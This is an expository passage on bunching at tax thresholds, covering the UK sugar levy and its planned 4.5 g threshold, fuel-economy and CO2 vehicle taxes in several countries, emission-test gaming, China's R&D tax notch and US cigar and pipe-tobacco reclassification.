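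Sales of full-sugar cola for drinking at home fell by about 2.5 million litres a week, or 20%, while sales of the diet versions rose by 2.1 million. Sales of energy drinks in small containers kept growing. These estimates have no comparison group, because the levy also affected sales of the other drinks that people bought instead of full-sugar cola. General inflation could therefore explain part of the price rise. But if the figures are roughly right, keeping the full-sugar recipe did the cola companies little harm, because most of the customers who gave it up switched to the companies' other drinks, and the companies and shops together raised its price by slightly more than the levy.

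Raising the price of a drink did less for public health than changing its recipe. The higher price cut the sugar people bought in full-sugar cola to drink at home by about a fifth, whereas a new recipe typically cut a brand's calories by half.

### How much of this was due to the threshold

Two features of the levy could have produced this response: its size and its abrupt cutoff at 5 g. Dickson and colleagues think the cutoff helped because it gave competitors a common target. A company that removes sugar worries about losing customers to rivals that don't. Under a tax on every gram, it would have to guess how far each rival would go. With a large tax that disappears at 5 g, it can be fairly confident that its rivals will reformulate too, and it knows where they will stop. The researchers point out that all the major brands that reformulated did stop just below the line.

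That pattern is weak evidence for coordination. A company that ignored its rivals would also stop just below 5 g, because further cuts save no tax. Two other findings in the same data count somewhat against the argument. Companies that reformulated early had no significant loss of sales to those that had not yet reformulated, so they didn't need their rivals to move with them, although they could not have known this in advance. The common target also failed in the two segments where coordination should have been easiest, since each had only two main brands. A defender could reply that two brands can also coordinate on not reformulating. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

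Brogaard and Vyas have a different objection to the shape of the levy, which is that the charge per gram of sugar falls as sugar content rises within a band. They argue that if the harm comes from sugar, each gram should bear about the same tax, or sweeter drinks should bear more per gram. At the 2025 rates of 19.4p and 25.9p a litre, the levy on a drink with 5 g of sugar per 100 ml is 38.8p for every 100 g of sugar. It is 24.6p for a drink with 7.9 g per 100 ml and 17.3p for one with 15 g. They point out that a levy with thresholds could avoid this defect by raising the rate per litre within each band.

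A tax with a threshold but no step can produce the same bunching. South Africa and Ecuador tax each gram of sugar above a threshold, so the tax on a drink just over the line is almost nothing. Suppose the British levy took the kinked form described earlier, at 4.8p a litre for each gram above 5 g, and the invented company still paid 3p a litre for each gram it removed and 5p a litre for a new recipe. The tax on its 10 g drink would be 24p a litre, the same as under the actual levy. Cutting the drink to 5 g would cost 20p, so the company would reformulate to almost the same point as it does under the actual levy. It would also reformulate a 12 g drink, which it leaves alone under the step, because the tax would now be 33.6p and the change would cost 26p. It would leave a 7 g drink alone, because the tax would be 9.6p and the change would cost 11p, whereas under the step it reformulates that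 drink to avoid 18p.

The cluster of drinks just under 5 g in the British data is good evidence that companies responded to the threshold, but it does not show that a jump in the tax bill was needed to get that response. The jump matters most for drinks that start close to the threshold, and changing those drinks removes the least harm.

Brogaard and Vyas note that many countries charge the same amount per litre on any drink that contains sugar, and that very few tax sugar by the gram throughout, as Mauritius does. Mexico charges a flat rate per litre, so a company that halves the sugar in a drink owes the same tax as before, and the tax has to work through prices. Dickson and colleagues put the British reduction at about 6,600 calories per person a year, more than ten times the reduction that other researchers found in Mexico. The two taxes also differed in size, and the two countries in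 their drinking habits, so the design of the taxes can't explain the whole gap. But reformulation accounts for over four fifths of the British reduction, and a flat tax gives companies no reason to reformulate unless they remove all the sugar.

### The line moves to 4.5 g

In April 2025 the UK government proposed lowering the threshold from 5 g to 4 g, which would have taxed nearly every drink that companies had redesigned to fall just below 5 g. Public health organisations supported the proposal, but producers accused the government of "moving the goalposts" and said that most drinks between 4 g and 5 g already had as little sugar as was technically possible. Producers had an interest in saying so, and in 2016 the industry had cut sugar much further and faster than officials expected. In November 2025 the government chose 4.5 g and delayed the start from April 2027 to 1 January 2028.

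The levy will also apply to milk drinks and plant-based substitutes with added sugar, such as bottled milkshakes and iced coffees. Lactose, the natural sugar in milk, will mostly not count. Brogaard and Vyas give the example of a milk drink with 4 g of lactose per 100 ml, which would be exempt at 8.4 g of total sugar but taxed at 8.6 g. The average milk drink that people take home has 8.49 g, which means many will start very close to the new threshold.

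This creates new boundaries for companies to dispute. Under the draft clauses from HM Treasury and HMRC, lactose added as an ingredient counts as ordinary sugar, which closes the most obvious loophole. If a company cannot adequately prove how much lactose its drink contains, HMRC can set a reasonable figure. Drinking yoghurts remain outside the levy if they are at least 90% fermented milk and are not thinned with any other liquid. The maker of a sweet yoghurt drink with 85% fermented milk may therefore find it cheaper to add yoghurt than to remove sugar, like the company that added fruit juice in the invented example.

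None of this is in force as of December 2026, because the change needs a Finance Act. HMRC's *Changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026) invited technical comments on the draft clauses from 13 July to 6 September. In its summary *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expected the Finance Bill to follow soon after the 28 October Budget and to include many but not all of its measures. The threshold stays at 5 g until the end of 2027, whatever Parliament does with the clauses.

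### Why more reformulation could mean less sugar removed

Brogaard and Vyas simulated the reform with a model of how people choose between drinks. They took buyers' response to prices from earlier studies instead of making a new estimate. They assumed that companies would pass on the whole levy and that a new recipe would not deter any buyers. Then they varied the number of newly taxed drinks that companies would reformulate, and how readily people would switch to other drinks. The table gives the resulting fall in sugar from soft drinks.

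| Newly taxed drinks that companies reformulate | People do not switch | People switch somewhat | People switch a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84% | 2.06% | 2.23% |
| 65% | 1.00% | 1.14% | 1.30% |
| All | 1.42% | 1.43% | 1.44% |

The reform cuts sugar most when no company reformulates. (Sugar falls even in the first column, presumably because the model holds spending fixed, so people buy fewer litres when prices rise.) Reformulation accounted for over 80% of the fall in sugar in 2018, but a typical recipe change then removed half the sugar, and no plausible price rise would have driven away half the customers. Under the reform, a drink at 4.9 g has to lose only 0.5 g, about 10% of its sugar, to reach 4.4 g. If the company instead pays the levy and raises the price, and more than a tenth of its customers switch to a sugar-free drink, people buy less sugar than they would have with the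 new recipe. A loss of that size is plausible, since full-sugar cola lost about a fifth of its take-home sales in 2018, mostly to diet versions.

Partial reformulation does worse than full reformulation in Brogaard and Vyas's analysis because they assume that firms first reformulate the drinks closest to the levy threshold. These drinks have the least sugar to remove, and reformulating them avoids the price rise. The drinks that would need larger cuts stay unchanged.

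The 65% in the middle row is the government's central assumption. It comes from the count of products on supermarket websites, so it may also treat some drinks as reformulated when they were actually withdrawn from sale. Conditions have also changed since 2016. A company whose drink is already at 4.9 g can save the full lower rate, now 20.8p a litre, by removing half a gram, a much larger reward per gram than most companies had then. But the remaining sugar may be harder to replace. It is difficult to say which of these matters more, and 65% could be too high or too low.

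The reform's effect is tiny in every version of the model. In the central case, people buy about 0.3 fewer calories a day, compared with 18 for the original levy. The reform brings 12% of litres into the levy, while the original brought in 33%, and it leaves the tax on the sweetest ordinary soft drinks unchanged. Those drinks become cheaper relative to the newly taxed ones, so the model predicts that people will buy slightly more of them. Brogaard and Vyas calculate that the government could have achieved the same average reduction by keeping the threshold and raising the higher rate by about 7p a litre. The households that consume the most sugar would then have cut 0.62 calories a day from soft drinks, compared with 0.42 under the reform. The government had decided not to consult on the higher rate or on a third band for the sweetest drinks.

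### Paying for the redesign twice

Companies that cut their drinks to 4.9 g now have to pay for a second recipe or start paying the levy. The invented company from earlier spent 20.3p a litre on cutting its drink from 10 g to 4.9 g. Getting to 4.4 g costs it another 6.5p, of which 1.5p is for the sweetener and 5p is for development and relaunch. It will pay this because the levy would cost it 20.8p. If the threshold had been 4.5 g from the beginning, the whole change would have cost 21.8p instead of 26.8p, so doing the work in two stages costs the company an extra 5p a litre, or £5 million.

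The 26.8p total is also more than the 24p levy the company was avoiding in 2018. If it had foreseen both redesigns in 2016, it might have decided to pay the levy and keep the sugar, unless it expected enough untaxed years between them to earn back the first £5 million. Brogaard and Vyas warn that, for this reason, setting a threshold and later tightening it can produce less reformulation than setting the stricter one at the start.

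There is still a case for lowering the threshold in stages. In 2016 officials did not know how cheaply companies could replace sugar, and some drinks that got down to 4.9 g might not have been able to reach 4.5 g. Some in the dairy industry also wanted a gradual reduction, arguing that makers of ordinary soft drinks have had since 2016 to reformulate. If the government had announced a schedule in advance, for instance 5 g in 2018 and 4.5 g in 2028, it could have kept the benefit of stages without surprising companies, because each could have chosen between one large change and two small ones.

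The surprise also affects what companies do next, because they have seen the government change the threshold once and know that it wanted 4 g. Some may go well below 4.5 g to be safe, and others may delay new recipes until they know the final threshold. The government has tried to reassure them by promising no further changes to the levy during this Parliament, but the next general election is due by August 2029, so the promise covers less than twenty months of the new threshold.

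## Vehicle records and bunching at fuel-economy and emission thresholds

Cars give researchers more to compare than the British drinks levy, which produced one large response to one main threshold and put every soft drink in the country under the same tax rules. Governments have set dozens of fuel-economy and emission thresholds, moved many of them, and often left whole classes of vehicle untaxed.

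### The Gas Guzzler Tax

The United States has charged its Gas Guzzler Tax on new cars with poor fuel economy since 1980. Under the schedule that took effect in 1991, the tax is zero for a car officially rated at 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg) or more and $1,000 for one rated at 22.4. It rises at each 1 mpg step below 22.5, to $1,300 below 21.5 mpg, $1,700 below 20.5 and eventually $7,700 below 12.5, for eleven notches in all. Light trucks, including vans and sport-utility vehicles, are exempt. The tax applies to few models (77 out of 1,248 in 2008), and most of those are fast, expensive cars that sell in small numbers.

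Sallee and Slemrod obtained a list of every model that had paid the tax, with ratings to a tenth of a mile per gallon. If makers ignored the tax, ratings ending in .4 and .5 should be about equally common. Between 1991 and 2009, 150 models had ratings ending in .5, just on the favourable side of a notch, and 99 had ratings ending in .4. A split at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 7 times in 10,000. Models might be more common at higher ratings within this range, which would put slightly more at .5 than at .4, but fitting a curve to allow for this raised the expected number at .5 by less than one.

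That list leaves out the notch at 22.5 mpg, because the tax authority does not record cars that escape the tax. Test results from the Environmental Protection Agency for 1998 to 2007 do cover it. Among cars within 1 mpg of the threshold, 82% were above it, compared with the 57% expected from a smooth curve. Sallee and Slemrod say this means that over two-thirds of the cars in that window had moved, but their percentages imply that only 25 in every 100 had, or nearly three-fifths of the 43 that would otherwise have owed the tax. That is still a large response to a tax of $1,000 a car. Sallee and Slemrod suggest that makers also wanted to avoid having a model officially labelled a gas guzzler.

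The exemptions make it possible to check whether something other than the tax, such as an engineering quirk, produced the pattern. The researchers calculated the same rating for 5,422 cars that were too efficient to owe the tax and for 3,236 light trucks that would have owed it if they had been cars, and found no bunching at .5 in either group.

Models with higher sales were more likely to be on the favourable side of a threshold, as expected if each redesign has a fixed cost. Doubling a model's sales was associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points in that likelihood. The lower tax could also raise sales by making a car cheaper, but buyers would have to be implausibly sensitive to price for this to explain a gap of this size. The exceptions to the bunching were mostly ultra-luxury cars, whose makers sell too few to spread the cost of a redesign and whose buyers may not notice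 a few hundred dollars.

The prediction that larger notches attract more bunching had less support. Among the taxed cars, there was no sign of this except at the 22.5 mpg notch. This is not a very clean test, though, because the largest notches are mostly at the bottom of the fuel-economy range, where the luxury cars are.

### What makers change at the last minute

A carmaker settles the engine, body and approximate weight of a model years before it goes on sale. It learns that the car will be rated 22.3 miles per gallon rather than 22.6 only when it tests prototypes, perhaps a few months before production. At that point it can still fit lighter parts, reprogram the engine or the gear changes, use a low-friction lubricant, choose different tyres, or add a spoiler or underbody panels to smooth the airflow. It cannot repeat the test until it gets a lucky result, because American rules require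 it to report and average all valid tests.

Most of these changes save a little fuel on any road. Skip shift, which forces the driver of a manual car to go from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds, is more doubtful. Sallee and Slemrod report a popular belief that makers install it to reduce the tax. They also report that drivers can buy kits to disable it. A car with the kit keeps its rating but presumably uses more fuel than the rating implies.

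Makers could also avoid the tax by building vehicles that counted as trucks. When the tax first reached cars rated above 20 mpg, in 1985, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg fell steeply, while the share of light trucks in the same range jumped. Sallee had earlier interpreted this as makers designing vehicles to qualify as trucks. Trucks also faced easier fuel-economy standards, so it is hard to say how much of the shift the tax caused. A count of cars near the thresholds would miss this response because it leaves out vehicles classed as trucks.

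### Canada's surprise in 2007

In March 2007 the Canadian government announced rebates of up to C$2,000 for efficient vehicles and taxes of up to C$4,000 on inefficient ones, both with notches. The announcement surprised carmakers, who had already designed and rated their 2007 models but had until the autumn to adjust most of their 2008 models. Sallee and Slemrod could therefore compare the same model before and after, without having to guess what the distribution would have looked like had there been no scheme.

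They matched 812 models across the two years. Of the 46 whose tax or rebate changed, 41 moved to a better band and 5 to a worse one. Seventy-one models had been within 0.3 litres per 100 km of a better band in 2007, and makers changed the rating of 56 of them. Twenty-six of these ended up just past the line they needed to cross, and only 3 just short of it. A general improvement in fuel economy could have produced much the same split between better and worse bands, but it would not have put so many more models just past the line than just short of it.

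Models that started close to a better band were also about twice as likely as the rest to improve by at least 0.3 litres per 100 km (28% against 13.5%). The two groups showed no real difference for improvements of 0.1 litres, probably because changes that small happen all the time. The matching left out models whose engine size had changed, so the estimates may miss some larger redesigns. The speed of the response still fits the account of late adjustments, because firms cannot design a new car between March and autumn.

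### What the adjustments were worth

Raising a car's fuel economy from 14.4 to 14.5 mpg saves very little fuel but saves its maker $900 in tax. To judge whether such changes are worthwhile, Sallee and Slemrod assumed that the harm from poor fuel economy equaled the average tax, about $800 for each mpg. An improvement of 0.1 mpg is then worth about $80 to society, but the maker of a car just short of an average tax threshold would be willing to spend almost $800 on it.

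The bunching among taxed cars implies that automakers raised the fuel economy of about 4% of models by one or two tenths of a mile per gallon. Averaged over all cars in the taxed range, these changes did an estimated $10.50 more harm than good per car. A smooth tax at the same average rate would have produced an estimated gain of $2.70 per car.

The result depends on the assumed harm. By the same formula, the adjustments would break even if each mpg were worth about $2,400, three times the assumed figure. The calculation also covers only the last-minute changes. The tax as a whole could still have been worthwhile if it persuaded makers to design more efficient cars from the outset, or buyers to choose them.

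### Heavier cars in Japan

Under the Gas Guzzler Tax, a carmaker can cross a notch only by improving a car's fuel-economy rating or moving the car out of the taxed category. Japanese carmakers could also add a few kilograms to a car, because its fuel-economy target fell in steps as its weight rose.

Ito and Sallee tested their theory of such rules on the Japanese market. They found that vehicle weights bunched just above the points where the fuel-economy target dropped. They estimated that carmakers had added an average of 110 kg, about a tenth of the car's weight, to 10% of Japanese vehicles. The extra weight increases fuel use, which the rule was meant to reduce, and makes the cars more dangerous to other people in a crash.

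A spike in the distribution of vehicle weights can show that makers responded, but not how much it cost them to add weight compared with saving fuel. To estimate this, Ito and Sallee used a subsidy that the government introduced in 2009 for individual models that beat a weight-based target. The fuel economy a model needed to qualify fell in steps as its weight rose, so a maker could reach the threshold by improving fuel economy, adding weight, or both. Ito and Sallee called this a double notch.

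Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subsidy requires 18 km per litre from cars of up to 1,200 kg and 16.5 km per litre from heavier ones. A car that weighs 1,190 kg and gets 16 km per litre can qualify by gaining either 2 km per litre, or 0.5 km per litre and at least 11 kg. A maker that adds the weight must have found this cheaper than improving fuel economy by another 1.5 km per litre. A car that starts at 1,050 kg would have to gain over 150 kg, so its maker is more likely to work on the engine. Because models started with many different weights and fuel economies, Ito and Sallee could use the redesigns to estimate the costs of adding weight and of improving fuel economy.

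Ito and Sallee compared models sold in 2008, before the subsidy, with those sold in 2012. In a later version of their paper, they report that the models that gained the subsidy usually landed just above the cutoff, and that most had gained both weight and fuel economy. The typical maker did improve the car's fuel economy, but by less than it would have needed to at the old weight.

Ito and Sallee put the resulting loss from more dangerous crashes at around $1 billion a year in the 2014 draft of the paper and at $686 million in another draft, or $1,525 for each car that had gained weight. The clearest figure for the published version compares whole policies. The weight-based standard cost twice as much as a flat standard under which makers could trade credits, according to High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, a University of Chicago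 summary. It was still cheaper than a flat standard without trading. These costs come from simulations, so they are less certain than the weight gains, which are visible in the records.

### Redesign or a different choice of car

European governments mostly tax cars on carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, measured in grams per kilometre on an official test, instead of fuel economy. For a given fuel, the two measures are nearly equivalent. The European studies often count cars sold, whereas the American and Canadian counts above are of models. The difference matters because buyers can switch to a car below a tax threshold without any maker redesigning its cars. The research group ICCT (2018) compared taxes across a wide range of emissions in five countries using only versions of the Volkswagen Golf with different engines and motors. If buyers in one of those countries switch to the version just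 below a threshold, sales will bunch there even though the range of cars on offer has not changed.

Makers and dealers can encourage buyers to switch to the version that qualifies by cutting its price. This response by sellers appears as bunching in the sales data, although the car is unchanged.

Spain provides the fullest estimates. Since 2008 its registration tax has been zero for cars emitting up to 120 g/km, 4.75% of the price from 121 to 160 g, 9.75% from 161 to 200 g and 14.75% above that. For a car that costs €26,000 before tax, about the average, going from 120 to 121 g adds €1,235 in tax. In *Vehicle taxes as a climate policy instrument*, Léon-Gómez, Teixidó and Verde (2024) applied the bunching estimator to new cars that private buyers registered between 2010 and 2020. They found about 388,000 more cars at or just below the thresholds than there would have been without the thresholds,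 nearly all of them at 120 g. The estimates at 160 g and 200 g were too imprecise to establish any response.

The response shrank from about 86,000 cars in 2010, or 13.6% of sales, to fewer than 8,000 in 2020, or 1.6%. The government never moved the thresholds, and cars became cleaner for other reasons, including European Union standards. By 2020, many cars would have been below 120 g anyway.

Léon-Gómez and co-authors estimate that the tax forgone was €335 million, or about €860 a car, and that the saving in CO2 was very small. In every year except 2010, the cars at the threshold would otherwise have emitted no more than 129 g/km. If the average one came down by 4 g/km and is driven 200,000 km, it saves 0.8 tonnes of CO2 over its life, so Spain gave up more than €1,000 of revenue per tonne. The 4 g/km and the 200,000 km are guesses, but the cost per tonne would still be high if the true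 saving were twice as large.

The Spanish estimates combine redesign, strategic pricing and buyers' own choices. Léon-Gómez and colleagues attribute the excess to carmakers, and note that makers often sell the same model in versions above and below a threshold. This makes it easy for makers to redesign a car, but also for buyers to switch versions, so makers may have altered far fewer than 388,000 cars.

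### The Dutch thresholds

In 2013 and 2014, the Dutch purchase tax and company-car tax had thresholds at the same emission values, but the purchase tax had a kink at each one and the company-car tax had a notch. In 2013 a private buyer paid no purchase tax on a diesel car emitting 88 g/km, and €125 for each gram above that. An employee who used a company diesel privately had 14% of its list price added to taxable pay if it emitted up to 88 g/km, and 20% if it emitted more. For a €30,000 car, going from 88 to 89 g/km added €1,800 a year to taxable pay.

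*The Effects of CO2 emission based taxes*, a student thesis by Kersjes at Leiden University, estimated the bunching separately for company and private cars. In the table, 30.9 means that the number of extra cars near the threshold was 30.9 times the number a typical one-gram bin there would have held without the threshold.

| Cars | Company, 2013 | Private, 2013 | Company, 2014 | Private, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
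| Diesel | 30.9 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| Petrol | 7.4 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 (not significant) |

Private diesel cars bunched almost as much as company cars, even though their buyers faced only the kink, where one gram cost €125, and kinks usually produce little bunching. The most likely explanation is that makers tuned their diesels to 88 g for company drivers, and private buyers then bought the same cars. Kersjes cites earlier work by Dimitropoulos that also found that makers responded strategically to the company-car tax. The table's estimates are imprecise, so the true difference between private and company cars could be larger.

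The Dutch threshold for petrol cars moved from 95 g in 2013 to 88 g in 2014, but a large spike in private sales stayed at 95 g. Buyers can respond to a new threshold right away, while makers need time to alter a car. Kersjes suggests that cars at the old threshold were still plentiful, and cheap enough to outweigh the tax. Some of the other spikes in 2014, at values with no Dutch threshold, may reflect other countries' taxes, since makers sell the same models across Europe. The thesis is weaker evidence than the American and Japanese studies, partly because Kersjes chose the range around each threshold largely by eye, but it is unusual in separating the two groups of buyers.

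Dutch buyers also changed what they bought. *Greening the Dutch car fleet*, from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), used a car ownership survey to model how households choose cars, and concluded that the reformed purchase tax had pushed sales towards small, efficient ones. Kok, in *New car preferences move away from greater size, weight and power*, separated the effect of buyers' preferences on average emissions from that of better technology, and found that from 2008 buyers were turning away from large, heavy and powerful cars. Both shifts could happen without any bunching at a threshold. Someone who buys a small hatchback instead of a large saloon may end up far below the threshold and save much more fuel than someone whose car went from 89 g to 88 g.

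### Britain and France

There is much less evidence on individual thresholds for Britain. Annual vehicle duty rose in steps with engine size before 2001 and has depended on CO2 emissions since then. In a footnote, Sallee and Slemrod suggest that the old schedule may explain why so many cars have 1,399 cc engines, but they do not test this. Makers use that engine size across Europe, so it could equally reflect another country's tax.

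Two features of the British duty give reason to expect less bunching than in Spain. Owners pay it yearly, and Kok (2015), in *Six years of CO2-based tax incentives for new passenger cars*, notes growing evidence that buyers respond more to taxes they pay at purchase. The amounts were also small. Léon-Gómez and colleagues reproduce a comparison of six European countries in 2018 in which Britain made much lighter use of CO2-based taxes than the Netherlands or Norway, where the charge on a car emitting 180 g/km or more could reach €20,000.

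The British company-car tax is steeper. Transport & Environment (2019), a campaign group, credits company-car taxes in Britain and the Netherlands with shifting drivers towards zero-emission cars. If so, drivers switched to a different kind of car, which would leave no cluster just under a threshold. The group was arguing for such taxes at the time, and its claim is about the whole market.

The French bonus-malus pays a rebate on low-emission cars and charges a tax on high-emission ones. The government adjusts it about once a year, and the top charges have risen steeply. A maker may therefore have only a year to earn back the cost of getting a car just below a threshold, which should discourage such redesigns. Léon-Gómez and colleagues show that during the 2010s the average official emissions of new cars fell further in France and the Netherlands than in Spain and Italy, which had left their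 taxes largely unchanged. These are national averages, so the drop in France could have come from buyers choosing different cars or from makers redesigning them. Countries with stricter taxes may also have had buyers who wanted cleaner cars anyway.

### From official ratings to emissions

National taxes reduced the average CO2 rating of new cars by about 1.3% across 15 EU countries between 2001 and 2010, or about a tenth of the total fall, according to PBL's *Fiscal Policy and CO2 Emissions of New Passenger Cars in the EU*. The figure includes all the taxes' effects, from bunching to smaller cars, and many governments had only just begun to tax CO2 directly in those years.

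Even a real fall in one country's new-car emissions may not reduce emissions across Europe. EU rules limit the average emissions of all the new cars a maker sells in the EU. If a tax leads a maker to sell cleaner cars in the Netherlands, the maker can sell dirtier ones in Spain and still meet the limit. Léon-Gómez and colleagues explain that when the limit is binding, higher emissions elsewhere offset part of the Dutch improvement. Dutch registration records would show the improvement but not the offsetting sales.

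Registration records can show that ratings cluster at thresholds, but they do not include how much fuel drivers bought or how far they drove. The ratings come from laboratory tests, which can differ from results on the road, and the Spanish study explicitly takes them at face value.

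## Tests of whether the product changed or only its measurement

A Spanish car with an official rating of 120 g/km is exempt from registration tax even if it emits 150 g/km on the road. A cluster of cars just below the threshold could mean that makers built cleaner cars, or only that they got better results in the test. Companies can also get some other products below a threshold by moving them into a category with a lower tax. Tax and registration records look the same in all these cases, so researchers need a second measurement that the company had no reason to adjust.

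### Test ratings and fuel on the road

For cars, the second measurement is the fuel people use on the road. Dividing the litres a driver buys by the distance driven gives the car's real consumption, which converts directly into CO2. If a car is rated at 120 g/km and its drivers average 150 g/km, the gap between laboratory and road is 25%. Some gap is normal, because many people drive faster than the test assumes or in heavier traffic. A gap that grows with each new model year is more suspicious, since driving habits change slowly.

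Makers can widen the gap by gaming the test, lowering the measured value without changing the car's normal performance to match. A maker might send in a test car with unusually hard tyres, or tune the engine for the speeds used in the test. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?*, report "startling increases" in the gaming of carbon emission ratings in the EU.

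Makers were under pressure partly from national taxes and partly from the EU standard for each maker's average emissions. The standard relies on the same ratings as the Spanish and Dutch taxes, though it is not a threshold levy. It took full effect in 2015 and was meant to cut emissions by 18%, according to *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2021). Using data from 1998 to 2011, Reynaert found that makers responded to the standard by cutting their ratings by 14%. They did this through new technology and gaming rather than by building smaller cars or selling more of their cleaner models.

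Ratings alone could not have revealed the gaming. In the abstract of a 2014 draft, Reynaert wrote that firms had complied by adopting new technology. He listed gaming alongside technology only in the later abstract. He also concluded that the standard missed its emissions target and that its benefits, including lower emissions, were not worth the cost to buyers and makers. He partly blamed EU politics, which led to weak enforcement.

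The EU began replacing its laboratory test in 2017 with a longer one meant to be closer to ordinary driving. Reynaert's data end too early to measure the effect, but he uses his model to estimate what would have happened if the original standard had been better enforced. Makers would have had to install more expensive technology, so car prices would have risen further and both buyers and makers would have lost more. But the CO2 savings would have been much larger, and the policy as a whole would have been worthwhile.

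A new test also makes old thresholds harder to interpret. If an unchanged car is rated at 118 g/km on the old test and 135 g/km on the new one, it crosses the Spanish threshold without emitting any more. Comparing ratings from before and after the switch would make cars appear to have become dirtier.

### Why buyers can gain from a false rating

Reynaert and Sallee find that gaming usually helps buyers, even though it gives them false information, because it costs firms less than honest compliance and some of the saving reaches buyers through lower prices.

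Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maker can reach the required rating with €500 of technology that saves the owner €300 in fuel. If the maker passes on the full cost, the buyer is €200 worse off. If the maker instead games the test for €50 and passes that on, the buyer saves no fuel but is only €50 worse off. Some buyers will choose this car over one that would have suited them better because they expect to save €300 in fuel. That mistake can cost them up to €300, but it costs nothing to people who would have bought the car anyway. If all makers exaggerate by the same amount, the ranking of cars also stays the same.

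The result depends on what the technology costs and what the maker charges. If the technology cost €200, honest compliance would leave the buyer €100 better off, and gaming would be a loss. Gaming would also be a loss if the maker still charged an extra €500.

In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European market, the benefit from lower prices substantially outweighed the harm from bad information over a wide range of assumptions. In a summary of the research, they put the harm from mistaken choices at about a tenth of the price effect under many of these assumptions. They also calculated that basing taxes or compliance on the rating roughly triples what a single maker gains by gaming it when all the others are honest. This increases the pressure to cheat even for a maker that would prefer to be honest.

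The finding covers the effect on buyers but not on the climate. In the invented example, the buyer is €150 better off with the gamed car than with the honest one, but the car emits as much CO2 as before. This is consistent with Reynaert's result that better enforcement would have cost buyers more and still been worth it. Because buyers can benefit from gaming, governments should not count on them to complain about false ratings.

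### Relabelled research in China

China's InnoCom programme creates a notch that rewards companies for being above a threshold. A company that qualifies as a high-tech enterprise pays 15% corporate income tax. The normal rate is 25%, down from 33% for Chinese-owned companies before a 2008 reform. The main condition is that research and development (R&D) spending exceeds a set share of sales. Since the reform, this share has been 6% for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those between 50 and 200 million, and 3% for larger ones.

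Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used confidential tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies in each size group bunched just above their own group's threshold and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned companies are a useful check because they had low tax rates before 2008 and did not bunch, but began to bunch at 3% when the reform abolished those rates. Using Kleven and Waseem's method, the researchers estimated that in 2011 the programme raised reported R&D by about 25% among large companies in the affected range, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

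They looked at the rest of the accounts to find out how much of the increase was real. Chinese accounting rules treat R&D as a type of administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. Reclassifying an office manager's salary as research therefore raises a company's R&D and lowers its other administrative expenses by the same amount, whereas hiring another engineer raises only R&D.

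Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the threshold in all three size groups. Among large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. No group showed a drop at another group's threshold. Chen and colleagues also checked whether companies had understated their sales, which would raise R&D as a share of sales, or moved costs out of other categories. They found no evidence of either.

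The drop is an imperfect measure of relabelling, because companies just above the line may differ from those just below it. Some may also have moved staff into real research, or started to correctly record research they had previously booked as office costs. The researchers therefore built a model in which each company chooses how much to spend on R&D and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the data for large companies, which do over 80% of the research. They estimate that, on average, 24.2% of the R&D reported by companies that responded to the programme was relabelled. The share ranged from 4% for a company at the tenth percentile to 42% at the ninetieth. When they assumed that a quarter of the drop in administrative expenses was genuine, their other main estimates hardly changed.

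The 24.2% is the relabelled share of all reported R&D, including research the companies would have done anyway, so relabelling made up a larger share of the increase. In the model, the median company that responded increased its real R&D by 16.4%. For example, a company with sales of 1 billion yuan might report exactly the 30 million it needs. If 24.2% of that, about 7.3 million, is relabelled, its real R&D is 22.7 million, up from about 19.5 million without the programme. Reported R&D has risen by 10.5 million and real R&D by only 3.2 million, so less than a third of the increase is real. The calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median.

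Even so, the programme did produce some research. A company may need both relabelling and real change to reach the threshold. In the model, overstating R&D by a little is easy, but larger overstatements quickly become harder to hide. Companies with few good research projects relabelled the most.

### Heavier cigars and pipe tobacco for cigarettes

In April 2009 the United States raised federal tobacco taxes, partly to stop smokers from avoiding the cigarette tax by switching to small cigars or rolling their own cigarettes. Congress taxed all three at the same rate per stick but left lower rates on two close substitutes. *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, describes what happened next.

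For tax purposes, small cigars weigh no more than 3 pounds per thousand, or about 1.36 g each. In 2009 the tax on them rose from $1.83 to $50.33 per thousand. The tax on large cigars was then 52.75% of the manufacturer's price, up to a maximum. On cigars that sold for $50 per thousand, a manufacturer owed $50.33 if they were small and $26.38 if they were large. Before 2009, small cigars had been taxed less than large ones.

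Many small cigars already weighed close to 3 pounds per thousand, the legal line between small and large cigars, so manufacturers could push them over it on the same machines, for instance by packing the tobacco more tightly. Some changed the label from "small cigars" to "filtered cigars" and kept much the same packaging. Sales of small cigars fell from 5.3 billion in fiscal year 2008 to 0.8 billion in 2011, while sales of large cigars rose from 4.8 billion to 10.3 billion. Treasury officials told GAO that they had no authority to recover the lost tax, because the heavier cigars met the legal definition of large cigars.

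Companies that sold loose tobacco for rolling cigarettes could get a lower tax rate by selling it as pipe tobacco, without changing even its weight. The tax on roll-your-own tobacco rose from $1.10 to $24.78 a pound, while the tax on pipe tobacco rose from $1.10 to $2.83. The law distinguishes the two by appearance, packaging and likely use, not by any physical property. GAO approached 15 pipe tobacco manufacturers, and the three that agreed to talk had all switched from roll-your-own. One had changed the cut but acknowledged that there was no real difference between the two products, and a representative of another knew of no difference apart from the tax.

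| Million pounds sold | Fiscal year 2008 | Fiscal year 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-your-own tobacco | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Pipe tobacco | 3.2 | 30.5 |
| Both | 22.9 | 35.7 |

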